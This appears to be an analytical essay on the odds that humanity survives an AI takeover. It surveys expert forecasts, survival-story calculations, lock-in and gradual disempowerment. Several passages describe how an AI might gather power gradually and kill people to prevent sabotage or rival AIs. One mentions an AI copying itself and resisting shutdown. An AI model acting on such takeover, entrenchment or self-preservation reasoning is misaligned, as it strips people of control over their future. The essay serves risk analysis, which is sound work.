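| The takeover itself, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Together these put the chance of extinction at about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

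"Death" here has an unusually broad meaning. It includes changing people against their will so drastically that they become someone else, and copying their minds into computers if they would object even after careful thought.

Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He also thinks it should make little practical difference whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely, because people would lose control of their future either way. But it matters a great deal for the continuity claim. On his figures, someone could accept that AIs will take over and still say that the human species will probably endure.

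### Would an AI bother to keep people alive?

The estimated chance of extinction depends heavily on whether AIs would have any reason to spare us. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would care about people even a little at 85%. One commenter on his notes follows the same argument but puts that chance no higher than 10–15%. Greenblatt accepts that everyone would die if AIs had all the power and no motive to keep people alive, so using the commenter's figure raises the chance of extinction from about 25% to at least 85%. Nobody can measure how a superintelligence would treat people, because none exists, so any estimate of whether it would care rests on judgement about how training shapes an AI's motives.

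In the discussion accompanying *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, other critics question whether a little concern would have the effect Greenblatt expects. A billionth of all reachable resources could still be an entire galaxy. One critic compares the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI with a slight liking for people might always find something it would rather do with the resources.

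Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, in which the AI is willing to give up a tiny fraction of its resources, however large they are. He points out that most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. This shows that minds can have such motives, but not that AIs will. His critics answer that he is generalising from humans alone, and that an AI formed differently need not share any particular human value.

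Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. He now thinks there is about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend even one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He thinks there is a 75% chance that trade would give them a reason to do so, provided they care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He has also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would cause something like extinction from 15% to about 25%. If his other estimates stayed the same, the total chance of extinction after a takeover would be about one in three.

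The critics also dispute how violent the takeover itself would be. Greenblatt argues, much as the Observatory does, that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. He adds that an AI could gather power gradually, and that killing people too early might provoke a dangerous response. His critics reply that coup leaders spare people partly because they want someone to rule or trade with, which an AI might not need. They also argue that people would be dangerous opponents to an AI only slightly more capable than humanity, because they might sabotage it or build a rival.

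Greenblatt agrees that weaker AIs would have more reason to kill. The limits of AI therefore make a takeover less likely, but could make it deadlier if it happened. Earlier in the same debate, a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* also thought a takeover could well kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer to 50% than 99%. These are the judgements of a few people who have thought hard about the question, and whether they agree is weak evidence about what an AI would do.

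### Catastrophe, extinction and permanent loss

RAND studied extinction, while the Observatory and Greenblatt were also concerned with control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) tries to fit such outcomes into a single framework. Its three permanent endpoints are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and the loss of human influence over the future. Ord's list is similar but has dystopia as the third. The paper treats catastrophe separately because people might recover from it.

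Under this classification, a permanent takeover that spared everyone would be the third endpoint. Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of only the first endpoint, so the chance that a takeover would end in some kind of permanent loss is higher.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the overall risk as the sum of two parts:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

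Here Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if a catastrophe occurs. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and that Q is 90%. The first part, the risk from catastrophes, is then 1%. If there is also a 2% chance that people will gradually and permanently lose control without a catastrophe, the total risk is 3%, and a study that covered only catastrophes would miss two-thirds of it.

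In the first part of the formula, recovery also matters as much as prevention. Raising Q from 90% to 95% would halve that part, and so would halving the chance of a catastrophe. Stores of food and knowledge could therefore reduce existential risk without making an AI safer, although they would help little against an AI that had taken control and meant to keep it.

The three endpoints can overlap, so we cannot simply multiply the chances of avoiding each one. If each chance is 90%, multiplying gives a 73% chance of avoiding all three, which assumes the endpoints are independent. The chance would be 90% if the same futures led to all three, and 70% if no future led to more than one.

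The formula helps keep track of the parts of the problem, but it is not evidence about AI. It follows from the basic rules of probability and would hold whether the true risk were tiny or enormous. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that it is neither a numerical estimate nor a demonstration of cause. Their "capability–control gap" is less useful. It is defined as what AI can do minus society's ability to control it, but neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can yet do the subtraction.

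Most usefully, they insist that each step towards extinction needs its own argument. An AI that could disrupt power supplies or help to start a war might still be unable to destroy civilisation, and one that could destroy civilisation might still be unable to kill the last survivors. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people would fail to stop the process and why nobody would escape it. RAND tried to do this for three kinds of attack and found that killing the last survivors was the hardest step. The Observatory answers that an AI with lasting control would have plenty of time to do so, but no one has shown that an AI could gain such control.

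## How likely do people think survival is, and what do their estimates rest on?

Nobody can yet show whether an AI could gain lasting control of humanity, so people estimate the odds. Their estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from a fraction of 1% to 100%. Most start from a story about how the disaster would happen. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead start by asking how humanity would survive.

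### Four ways to survive

The argument they examine has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these is false, and each could be false in two ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make AI that powerful.
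- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy people.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI exists and some of it would destroy people, but we reliably detect and disable it.

"Survive" here means that humanity lasts a few thousand years without going extinct, shrinking drastically or losing the ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity would still count as surviving if AIs ran the government but left people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

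Believers in a technical plateau argue that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep rising, that bigger language models will not learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI could speed up its own improvement, and that even human-level AIs might be dangerous enough if millions of them were in charge of factories and weapons. They add that a shortage of data might hold AI back for decades, but the barrier would have to last for millennia for humanity to survive this way. That last reply depends on their long time frame, and a delay of decades is more reassuring to anyone asking only about this century.

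A ban faces political obstacles. Governments do not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, they want its benefits, and they are in a race where each developer would keep the rewards while everybody shared the risk. An accident might change their minds, but the precedents are mixed, and none has lasted close to a thousand years. The Hindenburg disaster ended the airship industry, and the Three Mile Island meltdown set back nuclear power in the United States although it injured nobody. Cars, however, have not been banned even though they kill more than a million people a year.

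A dangerous AI could in principle improve humanity's chances of survival if its failures prompted people to act. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the device and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the resulting ban might have saved everyone else. A system's counterfactual effect therefore includes how people react to its failures. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that we should let accidents happen, and they admit that the size of this effect is hard to estimate.

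An AI can be aligned in their sense without being virtuous, so one that cared only about obscure mathematics would qualify if it left people alone. But most goals require energy and materials that people also need, and an AI may resist human control whatever its goals are. If an indifferent AI left us alone, its makers would try again to build one they could use. Greenblatt's guess that AIs would probably have some small motive to spare people is, in effect, a more hopeful estimate for part of this story.

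The objection to oversight is that small yearly risks add up. A 0.1% chance of a fatal failure each year would leave humanity only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 5% chance of lasting 3,000. If the risk instead started at 0.1% a year and halved every decade, the total over all future time would be only about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would fall so smoothly. They expect that new capabilities will sometimes advance faster than safety methods, and that developers will treat each safe system as permission to build a more powerful one.

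### Multiplying the failures

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the chance of destruction is:

P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

If each story has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the answer is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has an 80% chance of failing, it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary characters, each with their own view of how likely each story is to save humanity once the earlier ones have failed:

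| Character | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each survival story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high as a result. Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist is unreasonably confident and that the true chance of destruction is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving us would get below 5% only by also giving alignment and oversight at least a 75% combined chance of saving us if the plateaus fail.

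The phrase "given that" matters because the stories, like RAND's four requirements for extinction, may be linked. Suppose we are equally likely to live in an easy world, where each story has a 20% chance of failing, or a hard one, where each has an 80% chance. The chance of destruction is then the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.8⁴, or about 21%. Multiplying the four stories' overall 50% chances of failing, as if they were independent, would give only 6.25%.

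The answer also depends on how many stories we allow. A fifth with an even chance of working would cut the 6.25% figure to about 3%. RAND's main obstacle, the difficulty of reaching the last survivors, isn't a separate story here because an AI counts as "extremely powerful" only if it already has the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. The philosophers acknowledge that more stories could be added but doubt that this would vindicate the strong optimist. Their calculation shows what a person must believe in order to be calm, but it can't show which row of the table is right because all the numbers are illustrations.

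In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a similar argument with three stories: a technical obstacle, an alignment problem that turns out to be much easier than expected, and a moratorium on the race to superintelligence. He leaves out oversight. He also allows the stories to work together. An obstacle that delayed superintelligence until 2070 might give researchers time to solve alignment, and technical trouble and heavy regulation together might make developers give up even if neither would alone.

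Häggström thinks there is a real risk that people will be wiped out by the early 2030s, and he uses the list to challenge opponents of a moratorium. Unless they think a moratorium is impossible, he says, they must be relying on one of the other two stories, and he asks them how confident they are in it. An opponent who gives a technical obstacle a 50% chance must still be more than 98% sure that alignment will work out if the obstacle doesn't appear, in order to put the risk without a moratorium below 1%.

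### What the surveys asked

Surveys often ask about different events. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people on both sides of the debate use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk interchangeably. Even an alarming survey result may therefore provide little information about survival.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. They answered over three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy,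 and humanity has survived many events that fit this definition.

The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. LEAP also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions.

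The panel answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people) within five years. Respondents answered separately for a world where AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and for one where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

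In September 2026 the Institute put similar questions to AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading models. The results, with the median expert's answers from LEAP, are:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
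|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, with no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The chance of extinction should be lower than these figures, since most disasters of this size would leave survivors. Even so, 5% by 2100 is half the median expert's 10% estimate for a catastrophe of this size from any cause. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the century's catastrophic risk to AI if it progresses rapidly, and about 30% if it progresses slowly.

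The AI models' answers are weak corroboration. One model has matched superforecasters on a benchmark of questions whose answers become known, but that does not test its judgement about the year 2100. The models also learn from what people have written, including earlier forecasts of this kind, so their estimates are hardly independent. Their estimates for the period up to 2050 range from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

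AI researchers give much higher figures when the question is about permanent loss. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports a December 2024 survey in which the median estimate for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of respondents put it at 1% or less, and another quarter at 25% or more. Hanania takes this spread to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

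Question wording could explain part of the gap between these researchers and the LEAP experts, since humanity could be disempowered without anyone dying. Answers to the best-known series of researcher surveys, AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI, can also be misread. According to the wording reproduced in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". An answer of 5% for the worst outcome is not a 5% chance of extinction this century, because the question assumes the AI will exist, sets no deadline and includes bad outcomes that people might survive.

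Superforecasters and experts on various risks estimated the chance of human extinction in the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results are still widely quoted. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October, and participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI this century was 0.38%, the figure quoted in the Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The AI experts' median was nearly 3%, the figure quoted by IDM. Both groups made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence of what informed people think now.

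### Personal judgements

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at "&gt;10% within the next decade". This and the other figures that caused alarm that autumn were not survey results. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him and then restates his estimate as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, although his decade ends in 2036. She objects that the 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

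Other researchers described different events. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at about one in three. According to NDTV Profit, he said this was an intuitive assessment, not the output of a formal model. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano's statement includes no probability, and people could survive such a loss of control.

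The most startling estimate also covers the broadest range of outcomes. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as saying there is "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI will stop you from going about life normally. That could mean being dead or enslaved, or living through a war that AI had helped to start. The estimate from the four models behind AIRO is a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months. Both estimates can be right only if almost all of Shlegeris's 20% consists of disasters that kill fewer than 800 million people.

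These opinions are worth knowing because they are sincere and come from people who know the technology well. But people who know how to train an AI don't necessarily know how the world would respond to a dangerous one. Hinton, whose credentials are as good as anyone's, was more cautious. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

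### Do the numbers rest on anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that nobody should base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they reissued an essay from 2024 because, they say, the new estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They find only three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

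One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, but there are none of extinction by AI or of anything much like it. Another is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. That works fairly well for asteroids because their motion follows known physics, but nobody has such a theory of AI and society. The only way left is subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence, and they want policymakers to treat estimates of AI risk in the same way. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that does not rest on controversial beliefs.

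Forecasters normally earn trust by being right, but they can't earn it that way with forecasts of human survival to 2100. Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of forecasting accuracy, tests forecasts by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting. If everyone is dead by 2100, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If humanity is still here, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.62% chance and the AI experts about 97%, which is too small a difference to show who had the better judgement.

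Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, takes the spread of predictions as a sign that "we are clueless". The Irish Times quotes her view that we can learn little about the world from them, though she suspects the superforecasters are closer to the truth. The spread is slightly misleading, because much of it comes from mixing different events and deadlines. But even among the December 2024 respondents, who all answered the same survey, a quarter gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

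The best reply is to accept most of this criticism but deny that it leaves us free to ignore the risk. If there is no sound basis for saying 10%, there is none for saying 0.01% either, and a government that lets development continue is also acting on a guess, which is what gives Häggström's challenge its force. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification also applies to developers, who expose everybody to whatever risk there is because of their own controversial belief that it is worth taking. None of this supports any particular estimate, but it does mean that the unreliability of the estimates is a poor reason for confidence that humanity will endure.

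Forecasts can also be useful without being precise about extinction. Harford notes that AIRO covers smaller losses of money and life, which we can observe and might learn from about larger ones. LEAP also covers smaller losses, and its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. Narayanan objects to forecasts of extinction but not to forecasting in general. He advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

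People on each side can also say in advance what would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which sceptics and worried forecasters each spent between 25 and 100 hours. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The worried group would be somewhat less worried if no evaluator had found such abilities by 2030. Testing for these abilities can show which group should revise its estimates, but not how likely extinction is.

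### Starting from similar cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff tries to supply the past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor say are missing. He collects reference classes, which are sets of earlier events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. The frequency of disaster in each set is a prior, a starting estimate to adjust using other evidence. He describes the exercise as rough and full of judgement calls.

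The estimates vary widely by class. Across his estimates, a much more capable new species drives an average of about 6.7% of other species extinct, with a maximum of 67%. If AI is instead classed with other alleged threats to human existence, such as asteroids and supernovae, the average is about 0.005%. Using a geometric mean, which gives low estimates more influence, lowers the figure for new species from 6.7% to 0.5%.

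Another class is inventions that once seemed threatening. None has caused extinction, but a short run of harmless inventions does not show that the risk is zero. The statistical rule Freitas-Groff uses (a Beta prior with both parameters set to 0.5) gives the next one a risk of:

0.5 / (n + 1)

where n is the number of harmless inventions so far. If we count 7 of them, the risk is about 6%, and if we count 81, it is about 0.6%. His own results cover almost exactly this range, and they depend on what counts as a separate threatening invention.

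Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Critics call this method "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the comparison that suits it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff replies that the method at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. That is a fair defence, but the top of his range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, so a final estimate depends almost entirely on how someone adjusts from these comparisons. His more distinctive finding is that the comparisons suggest AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources people now have, which makes a large loss of control look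 much more likely than extinction.

### Estimates for one system

Almost all these figures are about AI in general. No published survey or forecast appears to estimate humanity's chances of survival both with and without a particular AI system.

LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios come closest to a with-or-without comparison for AI in general. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is eight percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow. But the two scenarios may also differ in their laws and in how cautious their developers are, so the difference can't be attributed to better AI alone. It also leaves out any deaths from other causes that better AI might prevent.

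AIRO makes a narrower comparison. Its models forecast the best AI's score six months ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Assuming a high score, at the 75th percentile of each model's forecast, raised the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The score belongs to whichever system is best at the time, so the comparison would be the same if one developer withdrew and a rival reached the same level.

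In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes giving forecasting models read-only access to a developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate, for example, the chance of a biological disaster within one, three, six or twelve months if the developer deployed its system. This would supply only one of the two estimates. The chance of the same disaster without that deployment would still depend on what other developers released.

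Even forecasts for AI as a class include assumptions about what people will choose to do. A commenter on Hanania's article suggests that some optimists give low estimates of doom because they expect governments to ban or curb AI, in which case it would be a mistake to cite those estimates as a reason not to restrict it. LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Cappelen and colleagues make the more general point that someone deciding what to do needs to know the chance of doom given a particular course of action, because an unconditional estimate already includes a guess about which course people will take.

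## Could people survive and still lose control of their future?

Humanity could lose control of its future without dying out, and Greenblatt's estimates imply that most AI takeovers would end this way. Evidence that humanity will survive therefore doesn't rule out permanent harm from an AI.

Chimpanzees have survived for a very long time, but whether they last another century depends mostly on what people do with their forests. People could lose control of their future in a similar way. They might be comfortable and well fed but unable to affect any important decision, and they would survive only as long as whoever held power allowed it.

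An AI can look beneficial if we consider only whether humanity survives, but harmful if we also consider whether people keep control of their future. Suppose an AI raises humanity's chance of surviving from 95% to 97%, but lowers its chance of surviving in control of its future from 93% to 80%.

### Catastrophes other than extinction

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes, of which extinction is one. The classes depend on what he calls technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest that could feasibly be achieved. The other three are:

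| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Industrial civilisation collapses, and the survivors never rebuild it |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed | A tyranny uses advanced technology to rule everyone for as long as people exist |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently ruins them | A rich civilisation on many planets wrecks itself in a war |

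A flawed realisation need not involve any suffering. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines with no conscious experience replace people, so nobody is left to enjoy what the machines build, even if it is magnificent.

These classes depend on judgements of value as well as predictions. People in a stagnant farming society might be content, and someone who thinks a contented life is enough would not call their situation a catastrophe. The classes also require permanence, but tyrannies and dark ages have always ended, so anyone who warns of a permanent one has to explain why it would be different.

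### Institutions that never change

Lock-in is a state of society so stable that later generations cannot change it. Many rulers have wanted this but failed because they died, their successors had other ideas, their soldiers changed sides or a rival conquered them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people do, could remove nearly all these obstacles. They think AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

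The founders would first have to record what they wanted. A written constitution is a poor record because every generation reinterprets it. With AGI, they could store a mind that understood their intentions, either an AI or a computer emulation of a human brain. If an unforeseen case arose ten thousand years later, officials could run the stored mind and ask it to decide.

The record would also have to last. Digital information can be copied exactly, so the institution could keep copies in many places, compare them and repair any that had changed. Suppose it has ten sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any century, and rebuilds lost sites from the survivors at the end of each century. If the dangers are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is:

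0.01^10 = 10^−20

A million years contains 10,000 centuries, so the chance of losing everything in that time is still only about 10^−16. Dispersal would protect the institution for the same reason it protects people from a single disaster.

Preserving the goals doesn't help if the AIs that do the daily work come to pursue different ones. Their goals might be stored separately from the rest of their knowledge, so that learning wouldn't change them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and experience can change them. If AGIs are similar, the institution could regularly restart its workers from the stored originals and use freshly started copies to check those that had been running longer.

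Finally, the institution would need to defeat its enemies. A human dictator depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, but AGIs could do those jobs and would not age. Rivals are harder to deal with, so Finnveden and colleagues make their claim about an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and defend. Little could threaten such an institution except aliens, the limits of physics and its own mistakes.

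The best reason to doubt this is that the figure of 10^−20 assumes the sites fail independently, but ten identical copies would share every flaw in their design. If a shared failure had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the institution each year, the institution would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years, however many sites it had. Also, nobody has run a complex computer system for even a century.

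Restarting the workers creates a different problem, because an institution whose staff keep forgetting what they have learned will struggle to cope with anything new. Letting them remember risks a change in their goals. The institution could have experienced AIs investigate and fresh copies make the decisions, but the fresh copies would have to understand what the experienced ones told them, and might be persuaded by it.

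Even if lock-in is possible, somebody would have to gain the power to impose it and want to do so. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, admits in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* on Cold Takes that lock-in is among the weakest parts of his case, and he describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues make a good case that AGI would remove the causes that ended earlier regimes, but their argument is about technical feasibility and gives little idea of how likely lock-in is.

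### People who are no longer needed

Humanity might also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues begin by asking why governments and companies serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote and choose what to buy. But these institutions also need people. A government that mistreats its citizens too badly risks losing the taxes and soldiers it depends on, which gives even people without a vote some influence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will end this dependence, roughly as follows:

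1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more and more jobs. Companies that keep human workers lose business to companies that don't.
2. Wages make up a shrinking share of income, so companies pay less attention to what ordinary people want to buy.
3. Governments raise their money from AI businesses and use AI for administration and policing. They no longer need their citizens' work or cooperation, much as some oil-rich governments can manage without taxing their people.
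4. AI produces most of what people read and watch, and increasingly shapes what they believe, including whether they should hand over more decisions to AI.
5. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. People who have lost their economic importance have less political influence with which to get it back.

At the end of this process, people could no longer change course even if nearly all of them wanted to. They might eventually lose the resources they need to live, so the process could also end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

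People might even become richer as they lose control. Suppose people direct 99% of an economy, and their part grows by 2% a year, while AIs direct the other 1%, which grows by 20% a year. After 28 years, the AIs direct about half of the economy. After 57 years, people have three times as much as they started with but direct less than 1% of the total, with no fall in income to warn them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as one that no single agent or event causes. In its scenario, AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to live, and much of the protection has to come from how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs. This matters for the continuity claim because, if thousands of systems each take over a little more work, removing one changes almost nothing, although removing all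 of them would prevent the outcome.

Critics answer that people who lose their jobs could still own the machines, live on investments or on taxes paid by AI companies, and use AI advisers to manage their money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the theory depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining extreme power. It guesses that some other versions are a tenth as likely as either of those dangers.

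But ownership may be less secure than this suggests. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas someone with only investments depends entirely on the state to protect those investments. Defenders of the theory also point out that formal rights can outlast real power. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has no say over most of it.

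The comparison with kings also counts against the theory, because kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later monarchs gave way peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who resisted. If people are as reluctant to give up power as kings were, we should expect open conflict.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about how society would respond to AI, and therefore discount the possibility of major conflict. He thinks they include the feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, such as people interpreting what is happening to them and organising. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door but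 people decide whether to go through it. History has many sudden reversals that nobody would have predicted by extending a trend.

This is a strong objection to the idea that people will slide smoothly into powerlessness. But Jedlička expects that anticipation of superintelligence could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any superintelligence exists. People might keep their influence by fighting for it, or the fight might itself be a disaster.

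People might also use AI to foresee the danger. If everyone had a competent and honest AI adviser, they could ask whether a proposed change would leave them powerless, and reject it if so. But a company or country that knew where competition was leading might still be unable to stop on its own. Some leaders might accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for life and left everything to AIs afterwards.

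*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might make better decisions and give them more of what they want. It is also easy to exaggerate how much control people have now, since even a large majority of a democracy's citizens can't simply order a company to switch off a data centre. These are good reasons not to treat every delegated decision as a loss. But people can correct a bad decision to delegate only if they keep the power to reverse it, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose that power.

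I think the argument about ownership is the most damaging to the theory as stated, but it is only partly reassuring. If AIs obeyed their owners and a few thousand people owned nearly all of them, humanity as a whole would not have lost control to machines, but almost everyone would still be disempowered.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Even if an AI's values came to govern the world for a million years, it would not follow that the AI had made a million years' worth of difference. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), proposes judging a long-term effect by three things:

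- Significance is how much better or worse the world is, on average, while a state of affairs lasts.
- Persistence is how long the state of affairs lasts once someone has brought it about.
- Contingency is how far it depends on that particular cause. If it would soon have come about anyway, its contingency is low.

We can make this exact. Let A be the number of years the world is expected to spend in the state if a certain event happens, and B the number if it doesn't. Persistence is A, and contingency is (A − B) / A. If significance is the value gained or lost per year, the whole effect is:

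significance × persistence × contingency = significance × (A − B)

Suppose an AI entrenches values that stay in force for a million years. If nothing else would have entrenched them, B is zero, contingency is 1, and the AI is responsible for the full million years. If a rival would have entrenched the same values ten years later, and they would have ended on the same date, B is 999,990, contingency is 0.00001, and the first AI's effect lasts ten years. If there was a 30% chance of such a rival, B is about 300,000, contingency is 0.7, and the effect is about 700,000 years.

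So very different answers can be true of the same AI and the same bleak future, depending a good deal on whether different developers' systems would have similar values. They might if companies train on much the same text and copy one another's methods. But if an AI's values came mainly from its maker's instructions, they could depend on who happened to be in charge.

The answer also depends on how we describe the state. No two AIs are likely to have exactly the same values, so if the state is "this AI's exact values govern", its contingency is close to 1. But its significance depends on how those values compare with the ones that would have prevailed without the AI. If a rival's slightly different values would have been equally bad, the significance is zero.

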